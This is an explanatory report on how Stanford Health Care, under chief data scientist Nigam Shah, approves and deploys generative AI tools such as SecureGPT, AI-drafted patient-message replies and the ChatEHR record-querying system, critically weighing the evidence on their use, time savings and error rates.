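# Nigam Shah on deploying generative AI at Stanford Health Care

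## Shah's role, the approval process and the first secure chat site

Nigam Shah is a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University and the first chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, the university's health system in Palo Alto, California. He started the job on 1 March 2022, reporting to the chief information officer, Michael Pfeffer, according to *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist* (Armitage, 2022). Since then the health system has brought generative AI, software that writes text on request, into several kinds of daily work. Staff have a secure chat website, SecureGPT, and clinicians have tried AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Stanford also built ChatEHR, which answers questions about a patient's record and runs predefined checks across many records.

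On the podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024), Shah described his job as bringing AI into clinical use "safely, ethically, and cost effectively". He trained as a doctor in India and meant to become an orthopedic surgeon, until a family friend talked him into trying a doctorate in the United States. Stanford Health Care has no chief AI officer. Its chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, explained in a talk covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that one person is responsible for telling good data science from bad, but all the leaders share responsibility for working out how to use AI.

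Shah has also co-founded three companies, according to Stanford Medicine's *Nigam H. Shah, MBBS, PhD*. One of them, Atropos Health, grew out of a Stanford project. When doctors can find no published study that fits their case, it gives them a report on how similar patients fared. Stanford Health Care buys that service, Shah said in 2025 on Becker's Health IT podcast, so he has a financial interest in one of his employer's suppliers.

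### Language models and patient records

A hospital keeps each patient's notes, test results, orders and messages in its electronic health record (EHR), which is both a database and the software that clinicians use to read and add to it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what comes next. Shah explains this by imagining a world with only two sentences, "Where are we going?" and "Where are we at?" After "where are we", the probability of "going" is one half. An LLM uses probabilities learned from billions of documents, and it can take account of many pages of preceding text. It processes text in short pieces called tokens, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once.

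Someone has to put information about a particular patient into that window before the model can use it. Pasting part of a chart into a public chatbot does this, but it also sends a copy to an outside company's computers. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable records on its behalf. A doctor's personal chatbot account comes with no such contract, and the hospital can't control how long the company keeps the text or who reads it.

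### The 2023 argument

Nine months after ChatGPT's release, Shah, Pfeffer and the health system's chief executive, David Entwistle, published *Creation and Adoption of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2023) in the medical journal JAMA. While doctors were asking how LLMs would reshape medicine, the three proposed asking how the intended medical use should shape the training of the models. In the abstract, they complained that people were using LLMs for medical tasks although the developers had not trained the models on medical records, and that these users were not verifying the supposed benefits.

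On the 2024 podcast, Shah explained the first complaint in more detail. An early GPT model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might respond with a similar request, such as to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because that is a likely next line. People had to teach the model what a proper answer looks like, a step called instruction tuning. Shah said nobody had done this for summaries of patient records, yet users gave the model a record and expected a good summary.

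The podcast's hosts said that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not rule out that it included medical records, and Shah conceded this. They also said that hospitals keep records largely to get paid, so a model trained on them may learn billing better than medicine. Shah replied that training should start with textbooks and guidelines and add only well-chosen records, so that the model learns "care as it should be, not care as it is."

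The first complaint is now somewhat weaker. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Stanford's own task-by-task tests, most models did well at writing clinical documents and communicating with patients but struggled to support clinical decisions. The second complaint does not depend on how good the models are, because even a fluent and accurate draft may not save anyone time.

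When ChatGPT was about a year old, Shah told the hosts that people were overestimating the value of LLMs in health care. He was concerned less with the models' abilities than with questions he thought nobody was asking: which systems built around a model would be worth having, whether every task needed one giant model when a specialized one might cost a tenth as much, and why health care should be "hostage" to technology companies whose models it could not inspect. As a thought experiment, he suggested that ten health systems and the five leading medical publishers pool their material, train a model on it and release it to the public. Stanford took a more modest approach with its later tools, which run on outside companies' models but use Stanford's own software to switch between them. This makes the hospital less dependent on any single supplier, though it still relies on the industry for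 models.

### How Stanford approves a tool

In 2023 Stanford Health Care also set up its Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL), the process through which it proposes, assesses, approves and monitors AI tools. The process begins with a proposal, which may come from a clinician with a problem, a researcher with a model or a vendor with a product. The proposal is then given a risk tier, which helps determine how much scrutiny it gets. The main review is the FURM assessment, which examines whether a tool is fair, useful and reliable. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Standing on FURM ground* that every AI system proposed for deployment had to have one. Shah later described a looser rule in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, under which a tool that transcribes Zoom meetings, for instance, would not need the assessment.

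A FURM assessment has three stages. In the first, reviewers decide whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem, look for alternatives that need no AI, and diagram who would do what with the output. They then simulate the whole workflow, because accuracy alone is a poor measure of a model's usefulness. If a model correctly flags fifty patients a week but the clinic has room for only ten, the other forty flags change nothing. The simulation therefore combines the model's accuracy with staff capacity and the costs and benefits of each outcome. Financial analysts separately project what the tool would cost to build or buy, run and maintain.

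Any ethics assessment is part of this first stage. A Stanford research group, HEAL-AI, carries it out and aims to finish within 30 days. Its staff interview eight to ten people for each tool, drawn from its proposers, intended users and patients, according to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*. They also consult a standing panel of patients, whom they train in the basics of AI. The interviewers look for places where these groups want different things. Shah told Becker's the questions are simple: what do you hope the tool does, what worries you most, and what is the worst that could happen?

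The reports go to the Data Science Executive Committee, a group of health system and medical school leaders who meet monthly to review them and decide which proposals advance. Callahan and colleagues described how the committee handled the first six, most of which were tools for predicting or detecting disease. Two advanced. One screens for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and would reach about 1,400 patients a year. The other improves documentation and billing codes for about 35,000 inpatients a year, and advanced despite the ethics review's warning that it could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs. A tool for spotting a type of heart attack in the emergency department did not advance because it would reach only about 150 patients a year. A plan to spare cancer patients unplanned emergency visits did not advance because it needed full-time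 nurses to contact them, which cost too much for the roughly 700 people it covered. The committee did not cite the model's accuracy as a reason for stopping either project.

Stage two covers where the data come from, what computers the model runs on, who owns the budget, and how staff will learn to use the tool. Stage three plans the trial and what follows it. In a "silent" deployment, the model runs on live data but nobody sees the output, so the team can check that it behaves as it did on past records. In a "loud" one, staff act on the output and the team measures what changes. The data science team had enough people to complete one stage of one assessment a month, and hoped to see three to five projects a year through to deployment. When the health system wanted to try GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients, the team shortened the process and carried out only the ethics part.

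Once a tool is in use, Stanford monitors its system integrity, performance and impact. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms. System integrity is whether the tool runs, including its uptime, its errors and whether a change elsewhere in the hospital's IT has disrupted it. Performance is whether its output stays accurate as medical practice and the resulting data change. Impact is whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For a sepsis alert, staff would check whether it ran overnight, whether the patients it flagged had sepsis, and whether anyone treated them sooner as a result. Each monitoring plan must name the measurements, the dates for reviewing them, the person who must act when they change and the action to take, which may be to switch the tool off. The paper acknowledges that this work is expensive for hospitals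 with small budgets, and that departments often disagree about what counts as success.

Shah drew a similar distinction between performance and impact in 2025, when discussing a different project. Stanford was preparing a pilot in which software would listen to a patient's visit, pick out a medical question from the transcript and send it to Atropos Health, the company Shah co-founded, for an answer drawn from past patients' data. Shah told Becker's podcast that such a system nearly always returns something, but that judging what it returns and knowing whether it adds value "are two different kinds of evaluations". He expected everyone in the field to be working on both over the following year.

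Shah's data science team sits inside the IT department, so its engineers and data scientists can work directly with the people who maintain network security, connect other systems to the EHR and manage the cloud computers. Shah and colleagues say this made their later tools possible. Faculty and students also work with the team and bring in new evaluation methods. One drawback is that the team coordinates the FURM assessments and also builds tools that have to pass through RAIL. The ethics group and the executive committee provide some check on this, but most of the published results on Stanford's tools come from the people who made them.

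### SecureGPT

When ChatGPT came out, Stanford's managers were unsure how staff would use it and whether they would expose patients' information, Sharp recalled in the talk that Healthcare Innovation covered. The managers responded by offering a safe place to experiment. It began in April 2023 as a sandbox, a closed test environment, and opened on 29 January 2024 as a website called SecureGPT. Staff can use LLMs there with protected patient information because everything stays within the organization's secure cloud. By early 2026, SecureGPT offered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

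The site also let managers see what people wanted from an LLM. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Unell, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 25,173 interactions by 3,913 users between December 2023 and May 2024, when the site offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data start a month before the official opening, so they must include some early users. GPT-4o-mini sorted the interactions by task, and about 64% related to health care. The largest category was writing for professional communication, at 23.9%, followed by enhancing medical knowledge, at 12.5%. Users averaged between six and seven interactions over the six months, which suggests that many were trying the site out rather than relying on it.

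Neither of those leading tasks needs much of a patient's chart, which fits the limitation Shah and colleagues describe. SecureGPT was not connected to the EHR, so to get a summary of a patient's history, a doctor had to find the relevant notes and results and paste them in. The summary could not include anything the doctor had missed, and for a patient with years of records, this process could easily take longer than reading the chart. Staff did find uses for text they already had. Pfeffer told Gamble, in *Sandboxes, Green Buttons and ChatEHR*, that staff had used the site to transcribe and summarize mental health conversations and that this saved hours of work, though he gave no measurements.

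Hong, Shah, Pfeffer and Lehmann surveyed physicians at several institutions in 2025, and 94% of respondents said that training was necessary for safe clinical use. Respondents also thought their institution needed to approve the tools. The survey did not show whether training reduces errors, but Stanford acted on these opinions and later required users to watch a training video before using ChatEHR.

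Shah and colleagues concluded from the usage patterns, model tests and survey that an LLM for clinical work needs the patient's full record in its context window, integration into the software clinicians already have open, continuous evaluation, and training. ChatEHR was their solution to the copying and pasting, but by their own timeline they conceived it in November 2023, two months before SecureGPT opened and before the usage study's data begin. The idea probably came more from the months in the sandbox than from the data they collected later.

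## AI-drafted replies to patient messages

Stanford's patients can message their care teams through a patient portal, a secure website connected to the EHR. Portal messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic, and clinicians often answer them after hours. In July 2023, while SecureGPT was still a closed sandbox, Stanford Health Care began a trial of software that drafts replies. The drafts appeared inside the EHR, so clinicians didn't have to copy anything into a chat window.

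Nigam Shah told NEJM AI Grand Rounds that his team played a supporting role in this trial. Patricia Garcia, Stanford's associate chief medical information officer, and Stephen Ma, a fellow in clinical informatics, led the research, as Armitage reported in *AI assists clinicians in responding to patient messages at Stanford Medicine* (2024). The Shah listed on the paper is Shreya Shah, a medical informatics director at Stanford Health Care, not Nigam Shah. She counts drafted replies among the higher-value, lower-risk uses of AI, according to Healthcare IT News' *'Lots of optimism' about AI among clinicians at Stanford*.

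### How the software drafts a reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's system drafted replies. When a message arrived, Stanford sent it to Epic, the company that makes its EHR. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epic chose to keep costs and computing down, sorted the message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from that prompt, the patient's message, the last clinic note and selected data from the record, such as the patient's name, age and allergies. The clinician saw the draft in the EHR and could click "start with draft" to edit it or "start blank reply" to ignore it, and nothing went to the patient until a clinician sent it.

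The software skipped messages that were not in English, had an attachment or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages clinicians replied to during the trial, 75% had a draft, 20% had none because of these exclusions, and 5% had none because of technical limits, such as too little computing power. GPT-4 received only one clinic note and a few selected fields, so it could miss information elsewhere in the chart.

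The University of California San Diego tried Epic's drafts that same summer. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) reproduce a draft to a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. The physician's reply was 59 words long, compared with 103 for the draft.

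### What the pilot found

The Stanford pilot lasted five weeks, and the paper covers 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and advanced practice providers such as nurse practitioners. The pilot had no control group, so Garcia and colleagues compared it with an earlier five-week period. It was one of the first published trials of AI-drafted replies in real clinical work, and its results reflect the models and prompts of mid-2023.

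Clinicians used the draft in an average of 20% of the replies for which they had one. This is the average of each clinician's rate, so someone who answered three messages counts as much as someone who answered 300. Clinicians had an average of 59.4 drafts available and used 8.6, or about 14% of all drafts.

The drafts did not save time. The average time from when a clinician last opened a message to when they sent the reply was 259.7 seconds before the pilot and 267.9 seconds during it, a change that was not statistically significant. Writing time, which a good draft ought to shorten, went from 146.7 to 149.5 seconds. A clinician with a draft has to read it, check it against the chart and correct it, which may take as long as typing a short answer. One clinician praised the drafts as thorough but said the software wrote almost a whole letter in response to a refill request that the clinician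 would normally have answered with one short sentence.

The survey results were more favorable. Of the 162 clinicians, 73 rated the burden of their EHR work both before and after the pilot. Their average task load, a measure of mental effort on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 61.3 to 47.3. Their average work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.95 to 1.62. Both changes were statistically significant.

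The same people reported feeling less burdened in August than before the pilot, but surveys like these can't establish that the drafts were the reason. Workloads may have changed over the summer, and people often respond well to a new tool or to knowing they are being studied, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the clinicians did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the drafts may have been less likely to do so.

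The results by role are another reason for caution. Gastroenterology's doctors and advanced practice providers used an average of only 1.1 drafts each in the five weeks. Yet the 21 who answered the surveys reported a 16-point drop in task load, about twice the drop among their counterparts in primary care, who used nine times as many drafts. The respondents may have been the heavier users, but one or two drafts still seem unlikely to have made that much difference.

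Opinions of the tool also varied by role. The recommendation score below is the percentage of respondents who would strongly recommend the drafts to a colleague (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage who gave 6 or less.

| Group | Available drafts used | Average change in reply time | Recommendation score | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors and advanced practice providers | 15% | +9 seconds | 13 | 30 |
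| Primary care nurses | 11% | −28 seconds | −60 | 5 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 44% | +54 seconds | 71 | 7 |
| Gastroenterology doctors and advanced practice providers | 24% | +20 seconds | −19 | 21 |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 29% | −9 seconds | 50 | 10 |

The pharmacists liked the drafts most, although they took longer to reply. The primary care nurses replied faster but disliked the drafts. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but how much people liked the tool clearly did not depend on the time it saved them. In the written comments, clinicians complained most about tone. Some wanted longer, warmer replies, and others wanted short, formal ones.

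### Efficiency and productivity

Shah recorded the NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview while the paper was under review, though the podcast came out in May 2024, after the paper was published. He said the amount of work had hardly changed but "the providers feel happier. They feel supported." He thought the drafts were helping, though not in the way Stanford had expected. This is a fair summary of the averages, but he spoke as if the drafts had caused the improvement, which the study's design could not establish.

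Shah distinguished efficiency, which he defined as less work for the same care, from productivity, which he defined as more care from the same resources. He said this distinction often gets him into trouble. He imagined a doctor who gets 200 messages a day and spends an hour each evening answering them, until an AI tool eliminates that hour. The doctor is far more efficient, but patients get the same replies and no additional patient gets care. Productivity has arguably fallen, because the hospital now has to pay for the software. Shah complained that companies pursue efficiency assuming it will turn into productivity, which often doesn't happen.

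One could reply that a doctor with free evenings is less likely to burn out and quit. Shah granted this and said that counting it could show a "marginal" gain in productivity. The gain might be larger. If a hospital gave the tool to 500 doctors and it lowered each one's chance of leaving in a given year by one percentage point, on average five more doctors would stay each year and keep seeing patients. Garcia and colleagues also cite research linking burnout to doctors cutting their clinical hours, so relieving it could keep appointments available. Both would be productivity gains in Shah's sense. But the size of the gain depends almost entirely on whether doctors stay in their jobs, which a five-week pilot can't measure.

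Shah's example also assumes that the replies stay the same. If AI drafts made replies quicker or clearer, patients would benefit even though the hospital treated no more of them, and a count of patients treated would not include that benefit.

In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), including Shah, consider how the same problem affects a hospital's budget. They point out that insurers pay for medical care, so a tool that only helps with paperwork adds a cost but no income. Hospitals justify buying one because they hope it will reduce burnout and turnover, or because they expect clinicians to see more patients in the time they save. In the second case, the doctor has to choose between adding a patient to the schedule and keeping the usual number in the hope of giving each one better care. Doctors who answer messages in the evening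 usually don't have this choice, because the time they save falls outside clinic hours.

The podcast's hosts worried that staff would be much less happy if hospitals used AI to get more output from each doctor. By output they meant relative value units, the measure of a doctor's work that US insurers use to set payments. Shah agreed that a hospital that defined productivity this way could "destroy morale in six months". He preferred to count how many primary care needs a health system meets for each dollar it spends. He asked why a primary care visit should cost $150 or more, and whether someone could provide one for $5. He said no AI company was promising that, because companies go after existing budgets and no health system has a budget for it.

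This only partly answers the hosts' objection. A hospital could also meet more needs per dollar by making the same doctors work faster, unless it counts staff exhaustion as a cost. It would also have to decide when a need has been met, since a five-dollar visit can miss a serious illness. Shah did not expect cheap visits to eliminate primary care doctors. He thought the doctors would hand over tasks such as adjusting insulin doses and do more of what a computer can't.

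In his evening-hour example, Shah imagined a tool that saves an hour and asked what the hospital gains from it. Stanford's clinicians, however, saved no measurable time in the pilot. At most, the same work felt lighter. That may still be worth paying for, but the case then rests on the surveys, which are the weakest part of the evidence.

Shah was still making a similar criticism of the field in October 2025. In *How is AI Changing Your Doctor Visit?*, an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), he said that patients' experience of care had not changed much and that the country seemed to be using AI for "things we already know how to do", such as automated billing. Drafted replies also fit that description, although he did not mention them. He hoped that AI would in time advance the understanding of disease and improve how doctors practice, but warned researchers not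 to overpromise.

### Later evidence from other hospitals

Unlike Stanford's, the San Diego trial included a comparison with doctors who did not have the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 25 volunteers to get the drafts at once and 27 to get them three weeks later. They used 70 doctors who had not volunteered as a further comparison. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer, but the time spent writing replies did not change significantly. The drafts may not explain all of the increase in reading time, because the typical reading time in the delayed group rose from 25 to 29 seconds before it received them. The trial was large enough to detect a saving of about 20%, so it could have missed a smaller one.

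Some evidence suggests that drafts speed up replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* covers 75 health workers in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts, and patients waited 6.76% less time for an answer. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. But the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to look through.

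*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, only seven of them in working EHRs. Evaluators often rated the AI's replies as accurate as clinicians' and more empathetic. In live use, the review found no strong evidence of time savings, though clinicians often felt less burdened. It put average use at no more than 20%, but its own table includes a trial at one hospital where use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, after nurses had joined. The risks were mostly small, but in a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts could have led to severe harm or death if a doctor had sent them unchanged.

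In May 2026, Guo, Hu and colleagues reported similar findings in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. They counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low use, inconsistent time savings and a need to edit nearly every draft. Their review shares several authors and many studies with the earlier one, so it is an update rather than an independent check. It covers only work published up to September 2025, most of it on models that are now old.

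Newer research suggests that fitting drafts to the individual doctor might help. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and compared AI-written replies with real ones. They concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). When they adapted the AI to how each doctor communicates, accuracy improved by 33% and editing fell by 26%. Adapting drafts this way would address the disagreement over tone and length that Stanford's clinicians expressed three years earlier.

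### Stanford's later results

After the pilot, Stanford gave the drafts to more clinicians, as planned. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, analyzed Stanford messages with drafts from 11 specialties, dating from October 2024 to January 2025. In January 2025, Stanford Medicine (2025) described the message software as the model for a new in-house tool that drafts explanations of test results. These are the latest published signs that Stanford was using the drafts, and it is unclear whether clinicians still had them in late 2026.

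Clinicians did not use a larger share of the drafts after they became more widely available. In a sample of 1,570 messages, clinicians had used 132 of the drafts, or about 8%. The comparable figure for the pilot is 14% of all drafts, rather than the better-known 20%, and the later sample covers more departments, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. There is no sign that clinicians came to rely on the drafts as they got used to them.

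A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57. The rate among ordinary drafts is probably lower, because Chen and colleagues took half of the 100 from drafts that an automated checker had flagged. Nearly all the faulty drafts had a problem with clinical reasoning, such as a recommendation that broke a clinic's own procedures. Clinicians seemed to be good at rejecting the worst drafts. The checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The discarded drafts more often left the patient's question partly unanswered or contained another patient's data.

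Omissions are harder to spot, especially for a busy reader. The drafts that clinicians used were 1.1 percentage points more likely to omit needed advice to seek more urgent care than those they didn't use. Clinicians used only 132 drafts, so the difference amounts to one or two messages and could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues built the checker to catch such errors before a clinician sees the draft. An LLM receives the patient's message and the draft, and classifies any error it finds using a list of 59 types. In the improved version, the LLM also receives up to five similar past messages with the replies clinicians sent. Its assessment matched the physician's exactly on 50 of the 100 drafts, compared with 33 without past replies.

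## The ChatEHR chat window: how it works and how often it errs

ChatEHR can give a model a patient's whole record, up to 20 million tokens, whereas the software that drafted replies to patients' messages gave GPT-4 one clinic note and a few fields from the chart. Clinicians use ChatEHR through a chat window inside the EHR. When Stanford University (2025) announced the tool, Shah said AI can help clinicians but is "not helpful unless it's embedded in their workflow". Stanford also runs automations on the same system.

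### From question to answer

To use ChatEHR, a doctor opens a patient's chart and clicks on the ChatEHR tab. The doctor selects data sources from a menu, such as notes, lab results and medication orders, and how far back to go, then types a question into a chat window. For example, a doctor in the emergency department might ask about the history behind a patient's chest pain, a use that Stanford was testing in mid-2025, according to Medical Economics (2025).

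The software takes the doctor's login and the patient's identity from the EHR, then fetches the record in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes two methods that the engineers tried earlier without success. They first used the hospital's reporting database, but it updates only overnight. Then they tried combining it with live messages from the hospital's systems, but found the two sources too hard to reconcile.

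Next, the system counts the tokens in the record and chooses a model based on that count. If the record is too long for the model's context window, the system splits it into pieces, processes them in parallel and combines the results into one answer. In the first three months after release, only about 35% of queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens. Splitting could make it harder to connect facts in different pieces, but Shah and colleagues do not give separate error rates for split records.

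The model also receives a system prompt, a standing instruction to use only the patient's record and, if the answer isn't there, to say so rather than fill the gap with general medical knowledge. The team chose this prompt from three candidates by testing each on five questions about each of ten patients. A physician scored the 150 answers, giving half a point to those that were incomplete or of limited use.

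The answer usually appears within 20 seconds, though a long record can take up to 50. Most of the wait for a long record comes from assembling it, not from running the model. The engineers' article mentions "sub-second response times", which can't refer to the whole process.

More than half of the sessions include records from other hospitals, which clinicians might otherwise overlook. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy on which almost 70 stains had shown only a cancer of uncertain type. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford, which led to a specialist review and a definite diagnosis. A careful manual search might also have found the earlier diagnosis. Epic sells its own AI summaries, but Shah and colleagues objected that it divides them by task and role, so a pathologist could not use them to review a chart before reading a slide.

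Shah argued in 2023 for models trained on medical records, but ChatEHR relies on general commercial models, and Stanford gives them medical records only in the context window. Models trained on records were not a ready alternative. In January 2026, Shah and co-authors judged that they were about as advanced as the models behind ChatGPT had been between GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*. They also generate plausible sequences of diagnoses, procedures and lab values, whereas a doctor using ChatEHR wants an answer in words.

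### Rollout and use

Fifteen people began testing the chat window in January 2025. Shah and colleagues report that the pilot ended in June with 150 users and 3,000 sessions, but elsewhere in the paper they give August as the date for the 150 users. August seems more likely, since DHInsights counted only 33 testers in an article that quotes Stanford's June announcement. The team presented its findings to executive leadership in August and got permission for a full release.

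On 9 September 2025, Stanford gave all its physicians and advanced practice providers, about 7,000 people, access to the chat window. They first had to watch a training video with tips on writing prompts and a warning to verify answers before basing decisions on them. Of 114 people who gave feedback on the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. Staff also held "prompt-a-thons", where users wrote and tested questions together.

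In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training. Shah and colleagues call all of them "routine users", but only about 729 had used the window in two or more weeks, and about 100 used it on a typical day. The departments that used it most were diagnostic radiology and infectious diseases. About three-quarters of sessions were a single question and answer, so most people seem to have been looking something up rather than discussing a case.

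Shah and colleagues also report 23,000 sessions for this period, which is probably too high. Elsewhere they count 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers, and they define "conversation" and "session" as the same thing. They also describe 8,000 queries as 35% of the total, which implies about 23,000 queries. The 23,000 figure therefore looks like a count of question-and-answer pairs, and the true number of sessions would be nearly 30% lower.

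By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's web page *ChatEHR*, which does not define "active user" or "session." If both session totals start from the September release and define a session the same way, the number of sessions per month roughly doubled after the first three months.

Duke University's health system has a similar tool called Scout. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, also after required training. In the next 29 days, 1,768 people used it for the first time. That is much faster than at Stanford, but Duke launched ten months later, when clinicians had had more time to get used to AI. Of the Duke users who had started early enough to be followed for six months, 46% were active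 in the sixth month.

In June 2026, Shah discussed ChatEHR in a 20-minute interview, "Teaching AI to Read Patient Histories", on JAMA Network's *JAMA+ AI Conversations*. In August, he and three colleagues published "Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine" in *Nature Medicine*. On its page, his lab calls that three-page article "human readable" and the 45-page technical report by Shah and colleagues "agent friendly". The error rates discussed here come from the February 2026 version of the technical report.

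### Why benchmarks were not enough

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical benchmark that Shah helped create. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Clinicians helped draw up a list of 121 tasks, ranging from choosing a treatment to scheduling appointments, and the team assembled 37 evaluations to cover the main groups of tasks. A panel of LLMs scored nine models against criteria set by experts. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best, with win rates of 66%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close at a 15% lower computing cost.

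Early MedHELM results helped Stanford choose the models for ChatEHR. Benchmark testing suits an automation, because the task is known in advance and the team can prepare correct answers, but users of a chat window may ask anything. The team found that only ten of the twenty most common tasks after release matched a task in MedHELM. Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use, so they began studying what people asked.

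GPT-4.1 rewrote each logged question as a short description of the task. For example, "Check the history for any heart problems" became "Review cardiology history". Another program then grouped similar descriptions. It started with 1,000 groups and merged those that were close together, leaving 849, so the number depends partly on the settings. Requests for summaries made up 30.3% of the questions, and record review, such as asking whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy, made up 27.6%. These shares are approximate, because two clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with the assigned task only 73.5% of the time on average.

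Users can also rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down, and describe the error if they choose thumbs down. Only about 5% of users rate answers, or roughly 50 people in the first three months. Two-thirds of their ratings were positive. The five most common tasks all had higher positive rates, from 72.6% for summarizing a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge, so the less common tasks must have had lower ones. Users also can't flag mistakes they don't notice.

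### Checking summaries against the record

To find errors that users had not reported, the team adapted VeriFact, a method for checking AI-written medical text against a patient's record. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the summary and the record into pieces of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
2. For each piece of the summary, the program finds up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest to it in meaning.
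3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM from Google, reads these and decides whether they support every clinically relevant fact in that piece of the summary. If they don't, it explains why in one or two sentences.
4. A second prompt asks an LLM to sort the problems in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies, and to rate how much harm the summary could do.

Stanford uses the term "unsupported claims" for both hallucinations, such as a summary mentioning an operation that appears nowhere in the record, and inaccuracies, such as a lab value given as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. The team checked for them in a month of pilot conversations and in a 10% sample of conversations after release.

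| | Pilot | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 1–31 July | 9 September–1 December |
| Conversations examined | 1,137 | 1,649 |
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The error rate fell only slightly, which suggests that accuracy held up when many more people started using the tool. The drop does not show that the tool improved, because Shah and colleagues do not report a statistical test of the difference, and the users and their questions had also changed.

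The number of unsupported claims also varied widely between summaries. Half of the summaries after release had at most one, so the other half averaged at least 3.7. If the 10% sample was representative, ChatEHR wrote about 7,200 summaries in those twelve weeks, containing nearly 17,000 unsupported claims.

How bad this is depends on how long the summaries were and how serious the errors were, and the paper reports neither. Two errors among 200 statements would be a much better record than two among 20. The second prompt includes an instruction to rate harm from 1 (no harm) to 5 (risk of death), but Shah and colleagues do not give the ratings. They do report that people who reviewed errors from the pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions attributed to the wrong person and misunderstandings of the overall plan of care, such as describing tests for a lung problem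 as tests for a heart problem. Only some of these could affect treatment.

The count is uncertain because an LLM did the checking. It could be too high. Two hundred 500-character pieces of a record total at most 100,000 characters, very roughly 25,000 tokens, which is a small part of most of these records. A true statement counts as a hallucination if the passage that supports it is not among those pieces. Under its prompt, Gemini must also reject anything that requires outside medical knowledge to infer, even if a doctor would consider it obvious.

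The count could also be too low, because Gemini's explanation may leave out some errors when a piece of the summary contains several. Gemini gives only one short explanation per piece, and the second prompt counts only the problems mentioned there. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's decisions on ChatEHR summaries, so readers can't tell which problem is larger. Duke also uses an LLM to look for errors in Scout's answers, but has people confirm each finding before reporting it as fact.

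The check also covers only questions that GPT-4.1 classified, based on their wording, as requests for a summary. "What is this patient's medical history?" counts as question answering, even though it calls for the same answer as "Summarize this patient's medical history", which counts as a summary request. Question answering made up 42.3% of queries, and the paper gives no rate of unsupported claims for it. In the classification prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, one example mistakenly gives a request for a discharge summary the number for "text classification" instead of the one for "summarization". This may have kept some summaries out of the sample.

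### What a summary leaves out

Even a perfect version of this check would miss omissions, because it covers only what the summary contains. A summary that leaves out a patient's drug allergy can still get a perfect score.

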